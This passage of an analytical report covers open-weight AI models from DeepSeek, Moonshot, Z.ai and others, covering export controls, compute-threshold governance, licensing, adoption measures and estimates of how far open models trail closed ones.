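In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final runs behind released models made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development. They put the share at 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), two Chinese companies that had to publish their accounts before listing on the stock exchange. DeepSeek has published no such accounts. If its share was in the same range, a $5.6 million final run would imply total spending on research and development computing of roughly $25 million to $58 million.

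### The reaction of January 2025

V3's cost had been public for a month, and R1 for almost a week, before the stock market reacted. By 26 January, DeepSeek's chat app was the most downloaded in Apple's App Store, just ahead of ChatGPT. The next day Nvidia's shares fell by 17 percent, which erased more than $500 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss by any company until then. The shares rose by almost 9 percent the day after.

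Investors seem to have reasoned that if companies could train good models on fewer chips, Nvidia would sell fewer. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that better methods and greater scale complement each other. The writer Benjamin Todd pointed out that a company using DeepSeek's techniques with ten times the compute would get a much better model.

Commentators called R1 a "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that shocked Americans into a space race. The surprise was similar, but Sputnik was the first satellite in orbit, whereas R1 followed an American model. DeepSeek also published the weights and most of the method, so American companies could copy whatever was new.

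President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. David Sacks, his AI adviser, argued that R1 showed Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's October 2023 executive order. Sacks said the order had held American companies back while Chinese companies faced no such rules. R1 is weak evidence for his argument, because OpenAI had developed and released o1 while the order was in force.

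Ball thought the real gap in American policy was in open models. Meta was the only American company releasing frontier models with open weights, and got as much scorn as praise for it in Washington. Congress had nearly passed the ENFORCE Act, which would have let the Commerce Department ban such releases. Ball accepted that open weights would become riskier as models improved, but he thought models at the level of o1 and R1 were not yet capable enough for truly dangerous uses. Until models reached that point, he thought, the benefits of releasing weights outweighed the risks.

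### Had the frontier become cheap?

V3's training cost was usually compared with OpenAI's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training its foundation models cost "much more" than $100 million, a remark that CTV News repeated. Part of the difference is due to the passage of time. The British government cited an estimate in 2023 that the compute needed for a given ability halves about every year. At that rate, a run that cost $100 million in 2022 would have cost about $25 million by the end of 2024. V3 cost even less, which is a real achievement, but it is an advance on a trend that was already well known.

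Developing a model also costs less when another lab has gone first. When OpenAI began work on o1, it had to find out which of many possible methods would work, and pay for those that did not. DeepSeek knew from o1 that long reasoning worked. Denain and Wu list several ways a follower can save money, from reading published research to training on a leader's outputs, but they are cautious about how far their own figures support this. MiniMax spent a larger share of its computing on final runs than OpenAI did, as expected if it could skip some experiments, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's.

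It is unclear how much DeepSeek itself borrowed from OpenAI. Ball thought it very likely that the company had trained V3 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, because V3 often claimed that OpenAI had made it. DeepSeek says in the Nature supplement that it trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. Either explanation would account for V3's claims, so Ball's evidence doesn't settle the question.

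R1 showed that a company with a couple of thousand good chips and a strong team could come close to a leader's published result within months, for a small fraction of what the leader had probably spent. Turning a strong base model into a reasoning model cost even less, under $300,000. R1 did not show that anyone could have produced o1 first for that money.

### Had the chip controls failed?

The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and some observers expected Chinese companies to be far behind by 2025. Ball gave several reasons not to read R1 as proof that the policy had failed. DeepSeek had bought its H800 chips legally. Nvidia had designed the H800 for the Chinese market to comply with the 2022 rules, but it was very close to the chip those rules were meant to keep out. The government closed this loophole in 2023, after DeepSeek had already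 bought its chips. The next generation of chips, which DeepSeek could not buy, had only just begun to reach American data centres.

Ball slightly overstated how similar the chips were. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100, but by Epoch AI's figures it exchanges data with neighbouring chips at less than half the speed. Much of the engineering in V3 compensated for this. DeepSeek trained the model so that experts on chips close to one another tended to work on the same tokens, which reduced slow traffic across the cluster. So the 2022 rules did hinder DeepSeek, but good engineers could overcome the slower connections.

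Ball's other argument was about the purpose of the controls, which he wrote were never likely to stop one Chinese company from reaching a given score. A country benefits from AI by running it for millions of people, he argued, and that takes far more chips than one training run. Some early evidence supported this. DeepSeek's service became slow and overloaded within days of its success, and Mowshowitz accepted the view that R1 lacked features such as tool use mainly because the company was short of compute.

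This defence is reasonable, but it makes the policy harder to judge, because it replaces a goal that R1 had visibly undermined with one that would take years to test. Many supporters had hoped the controls would keep Chinese models well behind. R1 was good evidence that the 2022 rules had not done this, but very little evidence about the tighter 2023 rules, because DeepSeek had trained it on chips that predated them.

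### Was governing AI through compute finished?

Training V3 took far less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and turning it into R1 added only a little. A rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore have missed R1, which came close to the best commercial models. It would also have missed the six distilled models, which gained much of their skill from examples that another model had generated.

R1 also exposed a weakness in training-compute thresholds that the 2023 proposals had hardly addressed. A reasoning model gets better results by using more compute when it answers, and these thresholds don't count that compute. If two developers trained equally large models, the one that let its model reason for longer would have the more capable system.

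The counterargument is that R1 left the link between compute and capability intact. DeepSeek got more from each chip, but it would presumably have built a better model with more chips, as would its richer competitors. If a threshold is meant to identify the companies most likely to reach a new and dangerous ability first, R1 gave no reason to think those companies would use little compute. Ball also expected reasoning models to need more and more chips to run, which would make control over chips more valuable.

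Both arguments are sound because they concern different uses of a compute threshold. R1 weakened the assumption that training compute identifies every developer with a model near the frontier, but it did little to weaken the narrower idea that compute identifies the leaders. Anderljung and colleagues had already warned that better algorithms would make a fixed threshold less effective, but lowering it every year, as they proposed, would have covered many more developers.

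### Builders, governments and control

R1 did little to weaken the assumption that frontier developers are few. DeepSeek was a newcomer, but it had a large cluster, a wealthy parent company and staff with years of experience running AI systems. Very few other start-ups could have done the same. However, a government that had relied on the Bletchley and Seoul lists would have known whom to talk to at OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Zhipu, but not at DeepSeek, which was about to publish the strongest open model.

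R1 did more to weaken the assumption that governments can control these developers. DeepSeek was certainly subject to China's government, but the American and British governments had no comparable power over it. Six months before R1's release, NTIA had proposed using the best closed models as an early warning of what open models would soon be able to do. In this case, o1 would have given about four months' warning of R1, whose publisher was outside American jurisdiction.

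DeepSeek also gave up more control than Meta had. It released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model with almost no conditions. In its release notice, DeepSeek explicitly invited people to train other models on R1's outputs. Within days, a developer was running a compressed version of the full model on two Apple desktop computers. By September 2025, people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, more than any other open-weight reasoning or chat model there, according to Scientific American.

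Some of DeepSeek's safety measures run only on its own servers, so anyone who downloads R1's weights gets the model without them. On those servers, a program checks each user's message against a list of risky keywords and passes suspicious conversations to V3, which decides whether to withdraw the answer. According to the Nature supplement, R1 scored 89.3 percent with this filter and 35.0 percent without it on HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. Many of the failures were fairly harmless, such as reproducing copyrighted song lyrics, and the average over six safety tests fell only from 95.0 to 85.9 without the filter. DeepSeek recommended that companies offering R1 to the public build a similar filter, but it had no way to make them do so.

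## Who publishes near-frontier models now, and why?

R1 made DeepSeek famous, but several other Chinese companies were already giving away strong models. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025), counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that developed and openly released powerful models. It also reported that on 4 December 2025, 22 Chinese releases ranked above the best-placed American open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between models' answers. Fifteen of the 22 were versions of Alibaba's or DeepSeek's models, but five Chinese companies had at least one model ahead of gpt-oss-120b.

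Western companies have since published more, and the table shows the main releases up to December 2026. Most of these models are mixtures of experts, like DeepSeek's V3, so the last column also gives the number of active parameters, those the model uses for each token.

| Developer | Country | Model | Weights published | Parameters (total / active) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion |
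| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | early November 2026 | as K3 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | 28 August 2026 | – |
| DeepSeek | China | V4-Pro (preview) | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion / 49 billion |
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion / 8 to 16 billion |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3 (largest) | April 2025 | 235 billion / 22 billion |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 | promised in July 2026 | 2.4 trillion / – |
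| MiniMax | China | M2.5 | early 2026 | 230 billion / 10 billion |
| Xiaomi | China | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | autumn 2026 | – |
| OpenAI | US | gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | about 120 billion / – |
| Thinking Machines | US | Inkling | 15 July 2026 | – |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | 816 billion / 42 billion |
| Reflection | US | Beam 1.0 | October 2026 | 501 billion / 23 billion |
| Mistral | France | Large 4 | late October 2026 | 1 trillion / – |
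| Amazon | US | Ergo | 1 December 2026 | – |

Mistral released open weights for Large 4, The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon presented Ergo as an American alternative to the Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

DeepSeek published two V4 models under the MIT licence in April 2026 (The Decoder, *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*). In September, DeepSeek (2026) announced that V4.1-Flash had beaten the larger of the two, V4-Pro, on performance, cost and speed in tests by several parties, despite being a third of its size. The company began sending all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash as a stopgap until V4.1-Pro is ready. It updated V4.1-Flash again on 17 October, improving its coding and reasoning, according to TechNode's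 *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026).

In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) considered Z.ai's GLM-5 the leading open model in February 2026. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it held back the weights for two weeks. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the model had turned out better than planned at finding security flaws, and Z.ai wanted to strengthen its safeguards first. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws, but worse than both at exploiting them.

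The lead among open models changes hands quickly, and AI start-ups do not always hold it. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that on 20 October 2026, the top open model in the ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis was from Xiaomi, which is best known for phones. Three days later, Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, which took second place among all models, open or closed.

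Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, argues that this dispersed industry is a strength, because China would stay at the frontier even if one or two of its companies failed. He writes that dozens of Chinese companies have competitive models, including the food-delivery company Meituan. He dates Meituan's entry to June 2026, but one of its models was already on the December 2025 Arena list.

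The number of companies that can build frontier models is still fairly small, and "dozens" is too high. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, an essay from July 2026, ranked companies by their best model and put Moonshot third, Z.ai fifth and Alibaba eighth, with no other Chinese company in the top eight. The assumption of 2023 fails because the group changes too fast for a government to rely on a list of its members. An official writing such a list for the Seoul summit would have had little reason to include a phone maker or a food-delivery company.

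### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and sold access to it for eleven days before publishing the weights. It was the largest open-weight model yet, nearly twice the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It accepts text and images and can take in a million tokens at once. For each token, it uses 16 of its 896 experts. According to Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), this design and better training data let the company turn compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as it had with its previous model, Kimi K2.

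Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and was noticeably less pleasant to use. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card released with the weights, gives dozens of comparisons. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, K3 scored 67.5, against 70.0 for Fable 5 and 73.0 for Sol. K3 led on BrowseComp, which tests web research, with 91.2 against 88.0 for Fable 5 and 90.4 for Sol. One of its largest deficits was on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, where without tools it scored 43.5 and Fable 5 scored 53.3.

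Some of K3's wins are less convincing than they look. It beat Fable 5 by 42 to 35 on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, but Fable 5's service switched away from the full model on 35 percent of the tasks. Moonshot acknowledged that this may have lowered Fable 5's score.

K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, a note by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 AI chips linked together. Anyone can download K3, but far fewer people can run it at a useful speed. One enthusiast ran a compressed version of Kimi K2.5, an earlier model in the series, on a single Apple computer with 128 gigabytes of memory, at about 1.7 tokens a second. Most users will still access models of this size through a hosting company, as they did with Llama 3.1 405B.

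K3.1 Pro, which followed in the autumn, is the same model with much more reinforcement learning. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed their release the next day. Moonshot cut the price by a third, to $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that this was half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, the only model Artificial Analysis ranked higher at the time.

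### Why companies give the weights away

Three days after announcing K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, saw this kind of shortage as a reason for Chinese companies to publish their models' weights. He told Scientific American (*China's open AI strategy is changing the race*) that American export controls limit how many chips these companies can get, and that open weights "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that hosting companies have already built. Chan did not think the controls fully explained the strategy.

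A company hosting K3 on its own servers would ordinarily keep what its customers pay, which would weaken this explanation. Moonshot's licence addresses this by requiring any business that sells access to models, and whose corporate group took in more than $20 million over twelve months, to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Seven hosts offered K3 on the day Moonshot published the weights, and most matched Moonshot's price rather than undercutting it.

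The licence also reverses a trend towards more permissive terms, which Meinhardt and colleagues found among Chinese developers in 2025. R1, for example, used the MIT licence and Qwen3 used Apache 2.0. Moonshot's K2 licence of July 2025 only required very large commercial users to display the model's name. Z.ai used the MIT licence for GLM-4.5 but wrote its own for GLM-5.3. It requires organisations with annual turnover above $10 billion to undergo a safety review before offering the model as a service, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御*, 2026). Moonshot and Z.ai now grant fewer rights than they did before their models became more valuable, while DeepSeek has kept the MIT licence.

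Open weights also help a Chinese company reach foreign customers who would refuse to send their data to its servers, because they can run the model themselves or rent it from a host in their own country. The evidence that this helps sales is mostly indirect. Meinhardt and colleagues report that American companies, from large technology firms to start-ups, have widely adopted Chinese open models, and that Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the base for its main language model.

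Some concerns remain even when users run a model on their own hardware. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned in Scientific American that users might not know what was in a model or whether it was sending their data elsewhere. A host can block outgoing connections but cannot easily find out what a developer put into the training data.

The essay from Interconnects gives a simpler reason. It argues that most Chinese companies want to build the best possible model, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and began publishing weights because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from Silicon Valley. Its author had visited several of the companies, including Moonshot. Baidu's behaviour fits this account. Its chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, but the company released the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025, after competitors had won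 large followings with open models.

Attention may also attract investors. MiniMax raised $619 million when it listed its shares in Hong Kong, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. It is hard to tell how much its open models contributed to that sum.

Chinese chipmakers also benefit from open releases. DeepSeek tuned V4 for new Huawei and Cambricon chips and gave Nvidia and AMD no early access, according to earlier press reports relayed by The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’*. A popular open model that runs well on Huawei's chips gives other companies a reason to buy them. A closed model on DeepSeek's own servers would give them much less reason. DeepSeek gains too, since it expected to lower V4-Pro's price once Huawei made more Ascend 950 chips (Fortune, 2026). These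 benefits look more like a welcome effect of open release than the original reason for it.

### How much the Chinese state has to do with it

Luong writes that China has gone "all in" on open AI, with sustained government support. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half, and the central government subsidises access to models. The government has favoured open source since at least its 2017 national AI plan.

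However, DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state support before it became well known. China's premier invited its founder to a government symposium only after DeepSeek released V3. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that the state has mostly helped by creating good conditions, such as a large supply of well-trained engineers, and has not generally paid companies to publish weights.

China's leadership explicitly endorsed open-source AI only after Chinese companies had been publishing their strongest models for well over a year. President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, the same week that Moonshot announced K3. According to the Interconnects essay, no earlier public statement on open-source AI by a senior Chinese leader came to mind. The Beijing municipal government also showed its support with a news item,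 *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026).

The Chinese state endorses open models, but it can also restrict them. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad. Brand and Lambert thought commentators had overreacted, because the draft grants automatic approval to open-source technology, but they noted that the government could later use the same system to tighten control.

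### Companies that hold back

A company that already has many customers has less need for outside hosts or free publicity. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its main Doubao models closed. Alibaba, China's leading cloud provider, has long published smaller Qwen models, which developers around the world adopted, and sold its largest ones only through its cloud business. The open models bring in developers who may later pay for cloud services, and the closed ones give customers something they can buy only from Alibaba.

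Alibaba moved towards openness the weekend after K3's announcement, when it said it would release the weights of Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. One possible reason is that Alibaba would have struggled to charge a premium for a closed Qwen model if a rival's free one was stronger.

In the US, OpenAI and Google also publish some models but reserve their most capable ones for paid services. Nvidia can release more because it sells chips. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reports that Nvidia expects its open Nemotron models to increase demand for its hardware. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, designed Inkling for customers who want to adapt a model extensively.

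### How many people use the models

Nobody knows how much of the world's AI use runs on open models, because anyone with the hardware can run one privately and no one keeps a central record. There are three partial measures.

Models from Chinese developers made up 17.1 percent of downloads on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, and models from American developers made up 15.8 percent, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. In September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on the site. Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model, since an automated system may fetch the same file thousands of times, while a hosting company can fetch it once and serve millions of customers.

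Derivative models show what other developers choose to build on. In September 2025, 63 percent of the new derivatives on Hugging Face were based on Chinese models. By March 2026, Luong counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen alone. Many derivatives are experiments that few people run. Companies that adapt a model for their own products have little reason to upload the result, so the count probably misses much of the commercially important work.

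OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models, measures use in tokens. Axios reported that its five most used models in mid-July 2026 were all Chinese and open-weight, from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. Xiaomi's models reached nearly a fifth of all traffic within a year of their debut, according to Gul.

But OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and have good reason to look for low prices. Companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic do not appear in the figures. Counting tokens also favors cheap models, and a ranking by money spent would look very different. At the prices Fortune reported in April 2026, $25 bought a million output tokens from Anthropic or about 89 million from DeepSeek's V4-Flash.

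Lambert called the download counts very noisy but found that almost every other measure moved with them, especially on the balance between the United States and China. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that developers now choose Chinese open models more often than American open models. This evidence does not show that Chinese models have overtaken closed American models in total use. Adoption is also "brutally concentrated" in a few models, in Lambert's words, so not all Chinese publishers share in the success.

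### Who developed Composer 2?

The American company Cursor makes a program in which AI models write and edit code. In March 2026 it launched Composer 2, a model under its own brand. After reports that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, Moonshot publicly confirmed this and congratulated Cursor on the launch (message reproduced in Willison, 2026).

According to that message, at least three companies contributed to the product. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 and published the weights. Cursor then continued the pre-training and added a large amount of reinforcement learning, using a platform run by Fireworks, the American hosting company that had also offered R1. Moonshot called the arrangement an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor sells the result to programmers.

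The rules proposed in 2023 were designed for a model that one company would train, test, release and, if necessary, withdraw. For Composer 2, these jobs fall to different companies. Moonshot knows what went into the original training and how much compute it took, but its safety tests on K2.5 cannot cover abilities that Cursor added later. Cursor is in the best position to test the finished product and can stop selling it. Fireworks could cut off access to its platform, but none of the three can withdraw K2.5 itself. It is also unclear whether to call Composer 2 an American or a Chinese model.

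Moonshot's confirmation made this case unusually easy to trace. Even specialists make mistakes about other cases. Luong's paper, for example, states that DeepSeek built R1 on Qwen and Llama, which is true only of the six small models DeepSeek distilled from R1.

Borrowing is even harder to see when a company trains its own weights but uses another model to produce some of the training data. Nvidia's Nemotron models have long relied heavily on data from DeepSeek's models, according to Brand and Lambert. In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security issued an order to keep DeepSeek and its models out of federal civilian purchasing. Brand and Lambert could not tell whether the order would also apply to Nemotron.

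## How far behind the leading closed models are they?

Estimates published in 2026 put the best open-weight models two to ten months behind the best closed ones. Some of this spread reflects real disagreement about how good the open models are. The rest comes from different tests and different definitions of "behind."

### Counting the days

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated how far several of the main open-weight releases since 2024 lagged behind closed models. He used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale. He measured each lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat the open model's score to the day the open model's weights became public.

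Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days, because K3.1 Pro was still the best open model. The lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes the weights of a better model, which matches a more recent closed one, and then it drops. Plotted over time, the lag forms a sawtooth, with its low points on release days.

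| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag that day | Level dates from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 71 days | 13 May 2024 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 days | 12 September 2024 |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 95 days | 23 April 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days | 1 September 2026 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 days | 9 June 2026 |

The dates in the last column follow from the other two columns. The first three are the release dates of OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5.5, and the last is that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

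A lag in days does not show how far ahead the leading closed model is now. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, 31 points more than K3.1 Pro. K3.1 Pro's lag would have been 93 days even if Anthropic had never released Fable 5.2, because the lag is counted from the first closed model to reach 337, and higher scores do not affect it. Some researchers therefore also report the difference in scores on a given day.

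### Averages and near-ties

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, it estimated that open models had been an average of four months, or 8 points, behind since January. Eight points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. Index scores are estimates, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. If the open model beat an older leader in at least 5 percent of these recalculations, Epoch counted it as having caught up. When Epoch instead required the open model's main score to be higher than the leader's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

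The choice of rule changes the result for Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Under the strict rule, K2.6 had not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro and was at least five months behind. But the uncertainty in each score is several points, so under the looser rule K2.6 had probably caught up. The looser rule gives open models the benefit of the doubt, which makes sense for someone who wants to know how soon an ability might be openly available, but six months is probably the better estimate of the typical gap.

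A lag averaged over time is also longer than one measured on release day. Raschka's 64 days is K3.1 Pro's shortest lag, measured on release day, while the average over the following 29 days is about two and a half months.

In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3) and a gap of 7 points. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

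Raschka puts the same Llama model 71 days behind. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a 2025 analysis, found that more than a year passed before Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. So the model that Zuckerberg called frontier-level was level with the leader, about ten weeks behind, or more than a year behind, depending on the test.

### One model, two months behind or eight

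DeepSeek's V4-Pro is a useful case because several groups tested it soon after its release in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI based its method on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and:

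probability that model *i* solves task *j* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its ability scale, every additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4-Pro scored 800, a gap that multiplies the odds by about 14. If V4-Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a 93 percent chance.

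Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking skills. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covers V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out in June. AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. It also had them attempt whole attacks unaided on simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need around 20 hours to finish it. AISI regarded the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had fewer of them, and because a model might stall either from a lack of hacking skill or from an inability to follow a long plan.

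*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found much shorter lags for both models on the main Artificial Analysis index. CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* in July 2026. The table shows which closed model each open one matched, and roughly how old that closed model was when the open one came out.

| Measured by | V4-Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 (2 months) | On coding, between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 (up to 2 months) |
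| yaroslavvb, general index | Sonnet 4.6 (2.2 months) | GPT-5.4 (3.4 months) |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 (5 months) | Opus 4.6 (4 months) |
| AISI, cyber ranges | Below Sonnet 4.5 (over 7 months) | Opus 4.5 (just under 7 months) |
| CAISI, cyber | – | Opus 4.6 (4 months) |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5 (8 months) | GPT-5.2 (6 months) |

The two governments used mostly different tasks to test GLM-5.2's cyber skills, but their results agree well. CAISI's overall results, however, differ greatly from those of the developers and public indices. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4-Pro did badly, while DeepSeek chose which results to include in its own report.

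### Choosing the test

In its first week, Kimi K3 was either ahead of the closed models or well behind them, depending on the measure. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by Arena, the company that runs the voting leaderboard.

A week later, the British and American institutes published a joint test of K3's hacking skills, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", a network attack, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. The institutes also tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, while the strongest models did so in about 20 cases. K3 was still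 clearly better than GLM-5.2, the best open model a month earlier, and it completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts.

Lags seem to be longer on longer and less familiar tasks. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on AISI's short tasks and nearly seven on its ranges. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, gives a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of partly built IKEA furniture. The list also includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. That lag may matter more to someone working at home than K3's 95 days, since few people can run K3 themselves.

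### Leaked questions and practised tasks

V4-Pro's scores in CAISI's tests fall into a pattern. All figures are percentages.

| Test | V4-Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics, public) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
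| PortBench (software, private) | 44 | 60 | 78 |

V4-Pro was level with Opus 4.6 in science and ahead in mathematics, where all three models were close to the maximum. It was 16 or 17 points behind on the two tests whose questions are not public. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote, a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 showed the same pattern two months later. It was level with Opus 4.8 on the public science questions but scored 42 on PortBench to Opus 4.8's 61.

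A comparison of 17 benchmarks, published online in 2026, found a similar split. Open models lagged closed ones by roughly 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on eight private ones. The lag was the time between the first closed model and the first open model passing the same score threshold, with thresholds usually set at every 5 percent.

One likely reason is that questions from public tests end up in the training data, so the model has already seen the answers. A developer can also produce a high score without leaked questions by training on thousands of tasks that closely resemble the test. Epoch AI thinks that developers of open models do more of this than developers of closed ones, so it warns that its estimates may understate the lag.

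Faulty hosting may also make the lag on private tests look longer than it is. To keep their questions secret, people who run these tests often avoid the developer's own servers and rent the open model from another company, whose copy may not work quite as well. But this does not explain CAISI's results, because CAISI downloaded V4-Pro's weights, ran the model on chips it rented and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on the science questions. Some private tests may also have favoured closed models. For example, OpenAI had some access to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that the comparison counted as private.

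None of these objections seems large enough to remove the difference. For work unlike the well-known tests, open models are probably further behind than public scores suggest. For example, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, gave K3 a higher composite score than Fable 5 in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. But they wrote that the firm still preferred Fable 5 for daily work, partly because of the tools Anthropic supplies with it.

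### Looking back, and looking inside the labs

All these estimates measure how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open model. Most people would rather know how long open models will take to reach the level of today's best closed model, which nobody can measure until it happens. The two figures are the same only if the lag is stable.

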